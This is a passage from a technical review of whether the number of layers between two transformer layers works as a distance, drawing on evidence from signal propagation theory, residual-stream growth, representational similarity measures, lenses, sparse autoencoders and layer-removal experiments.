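Here $z$ is a standard normal variable and $q^*$ is the variance at which the neurons' inputs settle. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in its ordered phase, where all inputs end up with the same representation and $\xi_c = -1/\ln \chi_1$. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and nearly identical inputs drift apart until they are no more alike than any other pair. At exactly 1, the characteristic depth becomes infinite.

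Suppose $\chi_1 = 0.9$. Then $\xi_c$ is about 9.5 layers, and after six times that depth, 57 layers, only about 0.25% of the original gap remains. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images and found that training stopped working beyond a depth of about $6\xi_c$. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, makes $\xi_c$ finite for every choice of weight variance, and dropping even 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

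This is the clearest example of depth as a distance. The length $\xi_c$ depends on the weight variances and the nonlinearity, not on the data, so it meets the independence requirement. Dividing a number of layers by $\xi_c$ also lets us compare networks on the same scale, which provides the units that Filan found missing from Markov blankets. The chaotic phase resembles Wentworth's gas because it magnifies small uncertainties until they outweigh everything else.

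Unlike a gas, which keeps its energy as it loses the details, these networks keep almost nothing. Far beyond $\xi_c$, the output no longer reflects which inputs were alike. The magnitude of a single input fades over a somewhat shorter depth than the correlation between two inputs, but both fade. An argument for natural abstractions depends on some features outlasting others by a wide margin, and we have no reason to expect that from random weights.

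### Skip connections turn replacement into averaging

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, repeated the analysis with skip connections. Each layer now adds to its input:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + V\phi\big(W x^{(l-1)} + b\big) + a$$

The weights $V, W$ and biases $a, b$ are again random and the layers very wide. The networks have no attention or normalisation.

For tanh, the slower fading follows from a short calculation. Every layer adds about the same amount of squared length, so after $l$ layers the vector's squared length is proportional to $l$. Let $e_l$ be the cosine between two inputs' vectors, and let $F(e_l)$ be the cosine that the newest writes would have on their own. The new cosine is then a running average of the old one and the newest contribution:

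$$e_{l+1} \approx \frac{l\, e_l + F(e_l)}{l+1}$$

In a plain network, the new value would be $F(e_l)$ alone. With the skip connection, the newest layer gets a weight of only $1/(l+1)$, so each layer changes the cosine less than the one before it. The cosine still reaches a fixed point $e^*$, but the gap shrinks as a power of depth:

$$|e_l - e^*| \sim l^{-\delta^*}, \qquad \delta^* = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(e^*)^2}}\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

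where $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ set the variances of $V$ and $a$. The exponent lies between about 0.36 and 0.5.

In the slowest case, $\sigma_a = 0$ and $F(e) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin e$. If each layer replaced $e$ with $F(e)$, a small gap would shrink by a factor of 0.64 per layer, leaving about 0.002% of it after 24 layers. With the running average, roughly a third of the gap is left after 24 layers.

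A power law has no characteristic length, so doubling the depth always multiplies the gap by the same factor, about 0.78 in this example. Going from layer 10 to 20 shrinks the gap by the same proportion as going from layer 100 to 200, even though the second step spans ten times as many layers. If signals in a transformer faded like this, the ratio of two depths would be a better measure of distance than their difference, and layers 3 and 6 would be as far apart as layers 30 and 60.

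With ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, the cosine between any two inputs approaches 1, with a gap that falls as $l^{-2}$. The vectors end up pointing in nearly the same direction, but their lengths grow exponentially, so the straight-line distance between them grows too. Whether two inputs become easier or harder to tell apart therefore depends on whether a component responds to distance or direction. Direction is more relevant in a transformer, because its components read normalised vectors.

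These results are about random networks, and the evidence that they carry over to trained ones is mixed. Yang and Schoenholz trained residual networks on images of handwritten digits. They could predict which starting variances would work best, using the growth of the gradients for tanh networks and the straight-line distance between inputs for ReLU networks. The cosine, which fades as a power of depth, did not predict performance in any of their experiments.

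### Attention on its own erases differences between positions

Neither analysis includes attention, which can lose a different kind of information. Heads average vectors from several positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this happens extremely fast in a network made only of attention layers.

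They measure how far a state $X$ is from one in which every position holds the same vector, and call this difference $\text{res}(X)$. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and no skip connections or MLPs,

$$\|\text{res}(X^{(L)})\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X)\|^{3^L}$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the heads' weights, $d_{qk}$ is the number of dimensions a head uses to compute its scores, and the bars stand for a particular measure of matrix size. When $4\beta H$ is less than $\sqrt{d_{qk}}$, the bound guarantees convergence for inputs that start with a small enough residual. If the bracket is at most 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, the residual is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

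The collapse speeds up with depth because the attention heads compute their weights from the vectors they are averaging. As the vectors become more alike, every position computes nearly the same attention pattern, so the next round of averaging mixes them more thoroughly. Ordinary averaging would shrink the residual by a roughly constant factor per layer.

The end state is a matrix of rank one, with the same vector at every position, though that vector can still differ between texts. Pure attention would therefore do something close to what the Telephone theorem describes, losing whatever is specific to a position and keeping a small summary of the whole text. But the rank-one result lets positions attend to later ones, so it does not directly cover decoder-only models.

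Skip connections can prevent the collapse, because one route through the network skips every layer and preserves the original differences between positions. Dong and colleagues show that for infinitely many choices of weights the residual never falls below its starting value, however many layers there are. This is only an existence proof, and their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, so that attention does nothing. They leave a tight lower bound as an open problem. MLPs help less. They multiply the bracket by a factor $\lambda$, the most by which an MLP can stretch the difference between two inputs, which can slow the collapse or stop the bound from guaranteeing it. Dong and colleagues argue that layer normalisation makes no difference, because rescaling vectors cannot raise a matrix's rank.

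The researchers tested this on three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, all three models collapsed quickly. Adding the MLPs back did not help, but this is weak evidence about MLPs because their weights were trained with skip connections in place.

Dong and colleagues also measured how useful routes of different lengths are. One of their networks had six layers with two heads each, which gives $3^6 = 729$ routes, since a route can pass through either head or bypass both at each layer. Of these, 12 pass through exactly one head and 240 pass through four. After training the network to memorise random labels, they randomly sampled routes of a given length and used only their combined output. Routes through one head reached an accuracy above 0.8, while long routes did little better than guessing. Two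 other tasks gave the same pattern. In these small networks, short routes therefore carry most of the usable signal, even though the typical route is long.

### Dilution in the residual stream

Even a write that no later component removes makes up a shrinking part of a growing sum. Suppose the embedding and every later write have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. After $n$ writes, the stream has length $\sqrt{n+1}$, and its cosine with the embedding is

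$$\cos(x_0, x_n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

A 12-layer model makes 24 writes to the residual stream, which brings the cosine down to 0.2. A chain that kept 0.9 of its signal at each of 24 steps would retain 0.08 of it.

The comparison can mislead, partly because the embedding's cosine falls faster at first. It drops to 0.71 after one write, and the chain's signal falls below it only after about a dozen steps. The two numbers also measure different things. The chain has lost 92% of its signal, while the stream still contains the embedding at full strength. A component that reads only the embedding's direction gets 0.2 of the normalised vector with no interference from the other writes, and input weights five times as large could make up for the smaller size.

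If writes are equal in size and at right angles to each other, this kind of dilution also doesn't depend on how far back a write lies. After 24 writes, the stream has a cosine of 0.2 with the embedding and the same cosine with the most recent write. Every earlier component is therefore as near to a given reader as the one immediately before it, even after normalisation.

Transformers with random weights come close to this picture. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) analyses models that normalise the input to each block, as most current language models do. It derives that each layer adds a nearly constant amount of variance to the stream, so the stream's variance grows in proportion to the number of layers and its length grows as the square root of that number. Late blocks then change the stream's direction much less than early ones. In the equal-writes example, the first write turns the vector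 by 45 degrees and the 24th turns it by less than 12.

### When the stream grows exponentially

Training can change this. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream vectors grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, at every position except the first. A write of fixed size therefore loses about 4.3% of its size relative to the stream with each layer, so a recent write has lost less than an old one. This relative size halves roughly every 16 layers and falls to about a fifth of its starting value over the 36 layers from 5 to 41.

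The table compares the three kinds of fading, each starting from 1. In the middle column a step is one write, and in the last column it is one layer.

| Steps | Chain that keeps 0.9 per step | Equal writes at right angles | Stream growing 4.5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 48 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 96 | 0.00004 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

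The growth may occur because normalisation makes old content hard to delete. To cancel a vector, a later layer has to write its exact negative, but the layer's input has been rescaled and no longer shows the vector's original size. Writing new content slightly larger than the old is easier. If this explanation is right, training produced the growth because it reduces the influence of old content, and layer separation measures that learned effect.

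The exponential law applies only to writes that no later layer reinforces. In GPT-2 XL, the writes are too small to produce the observed growth if they are at right angles to the stream, so they must point partly along it. Later layers therefore reinforce some of what is already there. Those directions can keep or increase their share of the stream while others fade. This fits a natural-abstraction argument better than uniform decay would, but the growth rate alone doesn't identify which directions persist.

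Later measurements show that the rate differs greatly between models. *The residual growth landscape* divides the stream's length at the last layer by its length at the first in 43 open models with 70 million to 4 billion parameters. The ratio ranges from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B and does not correlate with model size. A first-layer write that nothing renews would keep a fifth of its initial share in OLMo-2 and less than a two-thousandth in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio doesn't show whether the stream grows steadily or in a single jump, so we can't calculate a decay length per layer from it. But the variation makes it hard to treat ten layers, or a quarter of the total depth, as the same distance in different models.

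Trained models also seem to depend on this growth. Rescaling the stream so that it grew evenly made next-word predictions worse in eight of nine models, and drastically worse in Qwen3-0.6B.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tracks the variance of each layer's output during training and likewise finds that it accumulates with depth. MLP outputs grow more than attention outputs, but both grow only moderately compared with the residual stream. The "curse of depth" is the tendency of late layers in such models to contribute little. One proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$ to slow the build-up of variance.

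If dilution were the main reason that late layers do little, correcting it should make models use their depth more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tests this and finds no improvement on three measures of depth use. A layer's share of the stream's length can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the output, which is a reason to treat the effects of removing layers as separate evidence.

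### Depth as the scale of a renormalization group

The renormalization group is a general method in physics for finding which details of a system matter at large distances. It averages over the smallest-scale features, rescales what is left so that it looks like the original, and repeats. Physicists call properties that shrink with each round irrelevant and those that grow relevant. A system that no longer changes under the procedure has reached a fixed point. If each layer of a transformer performed one such round, depth would be a scale in the physicist's sense, and the features that survived to late layers would plausibly be the ones that matter at large distances.

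In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) looked for signs of this in a very small model with six MLP layers, skip connections and no attention. They trained it to fill in masked tokens in artificial sequences with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Each token depended only on the one before, and the researchers controlled how quickly this dependence faded. The correlation length was about 1.2 tokens in one set of sequences and 6.7 in the other.

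Haggi-Mani and Rish measured the effective rank of the stream, roughly the number of independent directions in use. It fell from 14.4 to 1.7 over the six layers with the short correlation length, but didn't fall with the long one. They conclude that the network discards irrelevant detail and keeps what is relevant to prediction. They also measured how much each layer changed the pattern of similarities between tokens. With the long correlation length, nearly all the change happened at two of the six steps, and the middle layers changed the pattern very little. Removing detail gradually would spread the change more evenly, and they conclude that the network "does not implement an RG flow, but rather its outcome".

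Even that conclusion is doubtful. The model processes each position separately and receives a vector of zeros wherever a token is masked, so it can do no better there than predict the overall token frequencies, as Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge. But the training loss counts only the masked positions, so what the model does with the visible tokens doesn't affect it. The ranks that the paper reports come from those visible tokens, and training did nothing to make the model preserve relevant detail about them.

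The main finding also did not replicate in Haggi-Mani and Rish's follow-up, *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026). They trained the same kind of MLP network on sequences with the long correlation length, and this time the effective rank fell from 12.7 to 1.8.

The follow-up adds one attention head per layer and derives how attention should move the network's fixed point. Near a fixed point, a small disturbance in direction $k$ is multiplied by a constant at each step:

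$$[\epsilon_n]_k = (1+\nu_k)^n\, [\epsilon_0]_k$$

The disturbance dies out if $|1+\nu_k|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The formula assumes that every step applies the same function. The paper counts each layer as one step, although the layers have different weights. It therefore assumes that depth is a scale and then tests some consequences of that assumption.

In one of those tests, Haggi-Mani and Rish disturbed the first token along patterns that persist for different lengths of time in the sequences, and fitted an exponential decay across layers to each. They predicted that patterns which last longer in the text would also last longer in the network. On sequences with the long correlation length, the decay lengths varied more across patterns in the transformer (1.3 to 6.8 layers) than in the MLP network (1.8 to 2.3).

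The decay lengths did not follow the predicted order, though. The most persistent pattern had a decay length of 6.8 layers, but one of the fast-fading patterns had 6.6 and the second most persistent had only 4.0. The correlation between persistence and decay length was 0.44 in the transformer and 0.55 in the MLP network, which was supposed to show no such relationship. Haggi-Mani and Rish point out that six layers give imprecise fits and that each disturbance mixes several of the network's own directions. They also measured the disturbance by the angle between the original and disturbed vectors. That angle shrinks even when later writes only dilute a disturbance that is still fully present, so the fitted lengths cannot separate erasure from dilution.

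The transformer's effective rank is even harder to reconcile with the removal of detail. On the sequences with long correlations, where attention improved predictions, the rank rose from 12.9 to 25.4 in the first layer and was still 24.0 after the sixth.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) presents a theory of layered decision-making in which groups pass verdicts upwards. In one example, 27 units vote in groups of three, each group passes its majority vote upwards, and the process repeats until one verdict remains. That verdict can be positive even if only eight of the 27 votes were. Depth is a scale by construction in this hierarchy, because every level replaces three units with one and discards the individual votes. McCaul extends the framework to transformers by treating each update of the residual stream as diffusion between tokens, and depth as the scale. But a transformer has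 as many positions and dimensions in its last layer as in its first. Treating depth as a scale there would require evidence that the layers average away fine detail, and the injectivity results and the growing rank in the small transformer are both reasons not to assume that they do.

Renormalization can also be applied to neural networks without giving depth any special role. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) split the function a wide network computes into components and rank them by how strongly the network favours each one before training. They remove the least favoured components first, and the amount of training data determines which ones the network can learn. This lets them derive how error falls as the dataset grows. They write that the field lacks a precise notion of what "scale" means in data or models, and their own notion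 of scale orders the components of the network's function rather than its layers.

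## How similar the activations of different layers are

Researchers can also run a trained network on many texts and compare the states of the residual stream after different layers. In language models, the states after neighbouring layers are nearly identical by most measures, and similarity falls as the layers get further apart. This pattern is consistent with treating layer separation as a distance, but a stack of layers that only adds unrelated vectors to the stream produces much the same pattern.

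### What the measures compare

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between a token's vectors at two layers, averaged over many tokens. It doesn't depend on vector length, which is useful because vectors in the residual stream grow with depth. Applying the same rotation to both layers doesn't change it either, but rotating only one of them does.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the same texts relative to one another. Let each row of $H$ hold one text's vector at some layer, minus the average vector, and let $H'$ do the same for another layer. The matrix $HH^\top$ gives the overlap between every pair of texts. CKA is the cosine between the two overlap matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

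$$\text{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\langle HH^\top,\, H'H'^\top \rangle}{\|HH^\top\|\;\|H'H'^\top\|}$$

Rotating, rescaling or shifting one layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged. Within one transformer, ignoring rotation can hide differences that affect later components, because those components read fixed directions. If a layer only swapped the contents of two subspaces of equal size, CKA between its input and output would still be 1, but a head that reads the first subspace would receive what had been in the second. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data, reports CKA to compare overall structure and cosine similarity to compare the directions of individual vectors.

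Subtracting either score from 1 doesn't produce a true distance. With CKA, for example, the result can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose layers X and Z hold unrelated content in equal amounts, and layer Y holds both side by side. CKA is 0 between X and Z and about 0.71 between Y and either of them. The distance from X to Z through Y is then about 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1.

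*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that CKA and several related scores violate the triangle inequality in this way, and shows how to repair them. For CKA, the repair is to measure distance as the angle whose cosine is the score. The distances in the example are then 45, 45 and 90 degrees, so the detour is no longer shorter than the direct route. Another metric in the paper, the Procrustes distance, is the gap that remains after rotating one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that this gap depends on overall scale, so in a transformer the growth of the residual stream alone would increase the distance between layers. An angular version avoids this.

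| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | Rescaling; one rotation applied to both layers | No for 1 − cosine, yes for the mean angle |
| CKA | Shifting, rescaling or rotating either layer | No |
| Angular CKA | Shifting, rescaling or rotating either layer | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Shifting or rotating either layer | Yes |
| Angular Procrustes distance | Shifting, rescaling or rotating either layer | Yes |
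| Angular Procrustes distance after evening out the variance in all directions | Shifting either layer or applying any invertible linear map to it | Yes |

These geometric measures have some connection to what a component could read from the activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations gives upper and lower bounds on the average difference between what linear decoders extract from them.

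### A network as a path

Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, use angular CKA to treat a network as a path. Each layer's activations become a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the distance between two points is the length of the arc between them. They require this distance to equal the length of the shortest path between the points, as well as to satisfy the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality alone is not enough because it also holds for a rule that puts every pair of different layers at distance 1, which gives no information about lengths. With both requirements met, they can calculate how sharply the network turns at each layer and how far each step leads towards the correct answers.

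They applied this to image classifiers, some with skip connections and some without, using 1,000 test images from a set of small photographs. The path turned by about 90 degrees at nearly every layer. Training brought the turns closer to a right angle, although the researchers had expected it to straighten the path. For every 0.1 radians a layer moved towards the correct labels, it moved about 0.3 radians sideways.

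The path can therefore be much longer than the direct distance between its ends. In flat space, 16 equal steps that are all at right angles to one another end only four step lengths from the start. If only neighbouring steps are at right angles, the path can end even closer, since four equal steps can trace a square and return to the start.

Unlike a layer count, a length of this kind doesn't increase when a layer adds zero to the stream, because the representation stays where it was. There is also some evidence for dividing by total depth. Residual networks of different depths made similar progress at the same fraction of their depth, while progress in networks without skip connections depended much more on the absolute number of layers. However, all of these networks were image classifiers trained on one task, and none was a transformer.

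However, angular CKA fails the independence requirement, because it comes from a statistical test for dependence. Lange and colleagues also caution that the metric may not reflect how complex the computation from one layer to the next is. Like usable information, a measure of this complexity would probably not be symmetric.

### Adding vectors is enough to make states similar

The most careful comparison for language models is by Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They ran sixteen models on 10,000 passages of web text and averaged each passage's vectors over its token positions. The mean CKA between adjacent layers ranged from 0.856 in Pythia-160M to 0.988 in two OLMo-2 models. They also cite earlier work by Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found a Procrustes similarity above 0.99 between adjacent layers, which dropped substantially when they removed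 the part of each layer's output that the skip connection carries forward.

A short calculation shows why such numbers are hard to interpret. Suppose every layer adds a vector that is unrelated to all the earlier ones but varies across texts with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. After $i$ layers, the stream's covariance is $i\Sigma$. A later state, after $j$ layers, contains everything in the earlier one plus unrelated additions, so the covariance between the two is also $i\Sigma$. Therefore

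$$\text{CKA}(h_i, h_j) = \frac{\|i\Sigma\|^2}{\|i\Sigma\|\,\|j\Sigma\|} = \frac{i}{j}$$

Every layer of this imaginary network adds something entirely new, and nothing is ever removed. The CKA between layers 3 and 30 is only 0.1, even though layer 30 still contains everything in layer 3, because the new content outweighs the old. Between layers 30 and 31 it is 0.97. As in the tanh networks that Yang and Schoenholz analysed, the ratio of the two depths matters, not their difference. For a 32-layer model, the formula gives an average of 0.90 for adjacent layers. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, scored 0.964.

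Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities at all separations into one number, the effective depth. It works out as 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} \text{CKA}(h_i, h_j)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ each run over all $L$ layers, so the average includes every layer paired with itself. The effective depth is $L$ if the states have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. For unrelated additions it is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. The measured values ran from 1.08 to 2.30, but random weights give similar results, so these low values don't show that a model with dozens of layers uses only one or two of them. As a fraction of total depth, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.037 after training and 0.036 with random weights. The two scores differed by at most 0.018 in each of the nine models that were compared this way.

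Training does have a smaller effect. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored between 21% and 44% below the value for unrelated additions. Accounting for the embedding and the different sizes of the writes did not remove this gap. Accounting for how similar the writes are to one another more than removed it, so the layers of trained models seem to write partly similar things. The size of the gap also depends on the first token, whose vector in Llama-3.1-8B grows to about 310 times the usual length. Recording only the position after it increased that model's gap from 24% to 41%.

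CKA between whole states therefore doesn't measure whether information is lost. It can fall to 0.1 when nothing is missing, and it would barely change if a later layer erased one faint feature. To detect loss, we need to follow particular content through the layers.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compares how emotion vectors are arranged relative to one another at each of a Gemma model's 46 layers with their arrangement at layer 31. The similarity is about 0.9 up to layer 21, at least 0.998 from layer 27 to layer 40, and 0.949 in the last few layers, where normalisation distorts the comparison. The stretch from layer 27 to layer 40 resembles the plateaus that Jenner, Lang and Chan suggested looking for, although it is a plateau in similarity, not mutual information. We would also see this plateau if those layers did not change the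 emotion directions. The similarity is already 0.89 in the earliest layers, so it had little room to rise.

### Reading early layers with the final decoder

Another test of nearness is to give an early state to a late component. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies an intermediate state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if nothing more were added to the stream. Early layers usually give diffuse predictions, and later layers narrow them. But Barez and colleagues point out that a poor prediction is ambiguous, because an early layer may organise its content in a way the unembedding cannot decode.

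The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed in 2023, is meant to correct for this. It applies a learned adjustment to each layer, $\hat h = h + Wh + b$, trained so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. This training lets the adjustment exploit any correlation between the early state and the final output. Anthropic's 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that, on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step. So when the tuned lens decodes the answer at an early layer, the answer is predictable from that layer, but the model may not have computed it yet.

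The tuned lens's correction doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens and the logit lens on the vectors that represent images inside four combinations of language and vision models. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of the vectors interpretable than the logit lens did in one combination, but it did worse in the other three.

Even a perfect lens of this type would test only what the unembedding reads from a state. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the structure most relevant to the prediction took up fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. The remaining directions barely affect the next token through the unembedding, but disrupting them still damages the text that the model generates. An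 early state could therefore be far from the output by the logit lens and still contain the information that the next attention head uses.

### One dictionary for every layer

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare layers feature by feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature. They usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so it is unclear which latents correspond across layers.

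In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single autoencoder on the vectors from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They used a billion tokens of text and allowed 32 active latents per vector. Most of their models were from the Pythia family, but they also tried GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

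Latents mostly did not stay active in later layers once they had switched on. This was unexpected, because the residual stream preserves what components write. On a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, but that layer differed from token to token.

To measure this, they calculated the variance of the layer number, weighted by how active the latent was at each layer. If a latent is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, the variance is 0 within each token and 9 over both. In the trained models, a latent's variance within a token was roughly 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The variance over all tokens was itself large, between 54% and 88% of the total across latents. It would be 100% if all latents had the same average layer.

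Larger models had more similar vectors in adjacent layers, and the aggregate share broadly rose with model size. But when Lawson and colleagues instead measured the fraction of layers at which a latent was regularly active, they found no clear increase with model size.

These results are evidence against the idea that features enter the stream and stay there, but an inactive latent doesn't prove that a feature is gone. The autoencoder rescales each vector and keeps only the 32 strongest latents, so once later layers have written larger vectors, a feature's latent can become inactive even if the feature keeps its original strength. The dictionary could also contain a separate copy of the same feature for each layer. Lawson and colleagues found few latents with nearly identical directions, but this check would miss copies that point in different directions. They then used tuned lenses to translate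 every layer into similar coordinates, which should have made latents active at more layers. The spread within a token grew, as expected, but the aggregate share fell.

They also trained ordinary single-layer autoencoders and tested them on other layers. The table gives the percentage of variance left unexplained in Pythia-70M, with its layers numbered from 0:

| Autoencoder trained on | Tested on layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
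|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 7 | 38 | 63 | 66 | 68 |
| Layer 4 | 87 | 78 | 57 | 40 | 14 |
| All layers | 7 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 14 |

Here the error does grow with layer separation. Accumulation alone could explain the growth in the first row, since a dictionary learned at layer 0 has no entries for what later layers add. The second row is more informative. If layer 0's content were still prominent at layer 4, a dictionary trained at layer 4 should have entries for it, yet that dictionary fails to explain 87% of the variance. Most of layer 0's content must therefore have disappeared, changed direction or become faint. The error also grows unevenly, and in Pythia-410M it changes sharply between autoencoders trained on layers 4 and 5.

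A related method, the crosscoder, learns one set of features that jointly reconstruct several layers. Each feature has a separate direction in each layer, so it can remain the same feature while its direction changes. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design, joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector. They gave it up because every layer then shares the same feature activations, so nobody can plot which layers a feature is active in. This also limits what crosscoders can show about distance. A feature that spans ten layers may show only that its ten directions are active on the same texts, and researchers who use a crosscoder assume from the start that such groupings are worth finding.

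### A shared workspace in the middle layers

Anthropic's workspace study looks for content that a model writes once and many of its components can then use. It starts from the Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's learned correction with an average causal effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This matrix describes how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying it by the unembedding gives one direction for every token, and these directions represent words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, and the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers.

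The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with depth given as a percentage of the model's layers. When the researchers used CKA to compare the sets of word directions at different depths, the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle stretch and a short final one. Other tests gave similar boundaries. The lens gave nearly random readings until about 38% depth, after which its top word tended to stay the same from one token to the next. After about 92%, it mostly showed the next token. The researchers call the layers between these two depths the workspace. Rotation doesn't affect CKA, so the middle block doesn't show that a word keeps the same direction throughout.

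Part of the evidence that many components read word directions comes from the weights. The researchers fed different directions to the MLP in the next layer and measured the size of its output. In the workspace band, the response to word directions rose to roughly ten times the response to random ones, while the directions that individual neurons write got about the same response as random ones. This shows that the next layer is especially sensitive to word directions, but it doesn't show that a single write survives across the whole band.

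Some attention heads also copy word directions from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the 1% of workspace heads that do this most selectively, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's top prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But the model went from reporting a concept the researchers had planted in its activations in 54% of trials to reporting it in 9%.

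The word directions account for less than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. A similarity score for whole states mostly reflects the rest, so it could miss large changes in the word directions, which carry the content most widely available to later components.

One experiment comes closer to showing the kind of loss that the Telephone theorem requires. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. They then measured where the resulting vector lay on the line between the two unmixed cases. In early layers, its position changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% depth, it stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold, so many different mixtures ended up in almost the same place, while the choice of country survived.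 This test doesn't rely on the Jacobian lens, so it also supports the idea that something really changes at that depth. But it measures position along only one line, and the exact proportions might still be readable in other directions. Ordinary text also never gives the model such mixtures, so the same layers may discard much less when they process it.

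## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or patched

Two layers can have similar states even if the later one doesn't use what the earlier one wrote. To test whether it does, researchers change a trained network while it runs and measure the effect. In their results, the number of layers between two layers only weakly and unevenly predicts how much one depends on the other. The first and last layers have to stay in place, but middle layers can be swapped with a modest loss of performance, and neighbouring layers in the second half of a model barely affect one another's computations.

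### Deleting one layer or swapping two

A network with a residual stream can often still work without one of its layers, because the layer's input continues along the stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of this in transformers. Deleting the first layer did serious harm, but deleting any other layer barely raised the prediction error.

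Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also swapped neighbouring layers. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, and models with more layers kept more of it. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia, but did much less harm in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

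Let $f$ and $g$ be what two neighbouring layers write when they read a state $x$. The normal order gives $x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$, and the swapped order gives $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$. The difference between the two is

$$\big[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\big] - \big[f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of $f$'s write on $g$, and the second is the effect $g$'s write would have on $f$. If neither layer responds to the other's write, both brackets are zero and the order makes no difference. Lad and colleagues take the small drop in performance after a swap as tentative evidence that some operations in the network commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. Two such layers are one step apart in the chain of states, but neither needs to come first. A swap can't prove that a particular pair commutes, because it also looks harmless if the difference it makes has no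 effect on later layers.

Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Layers up to about the midpoint build features from the context, later ones turn those features into candidate next tokens, and the last few remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence. As evidence, they found that early heads attend more to the previous five tokens than late heads do, and that neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and averages over many tokens could hide differences in the depth at which each word reaches a stage. But if depth matters in stages, equal numbers of layers are not equal distances, because one layer at either end of the model can matter more than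 several in the middle.

### Rearranging the middle of a model

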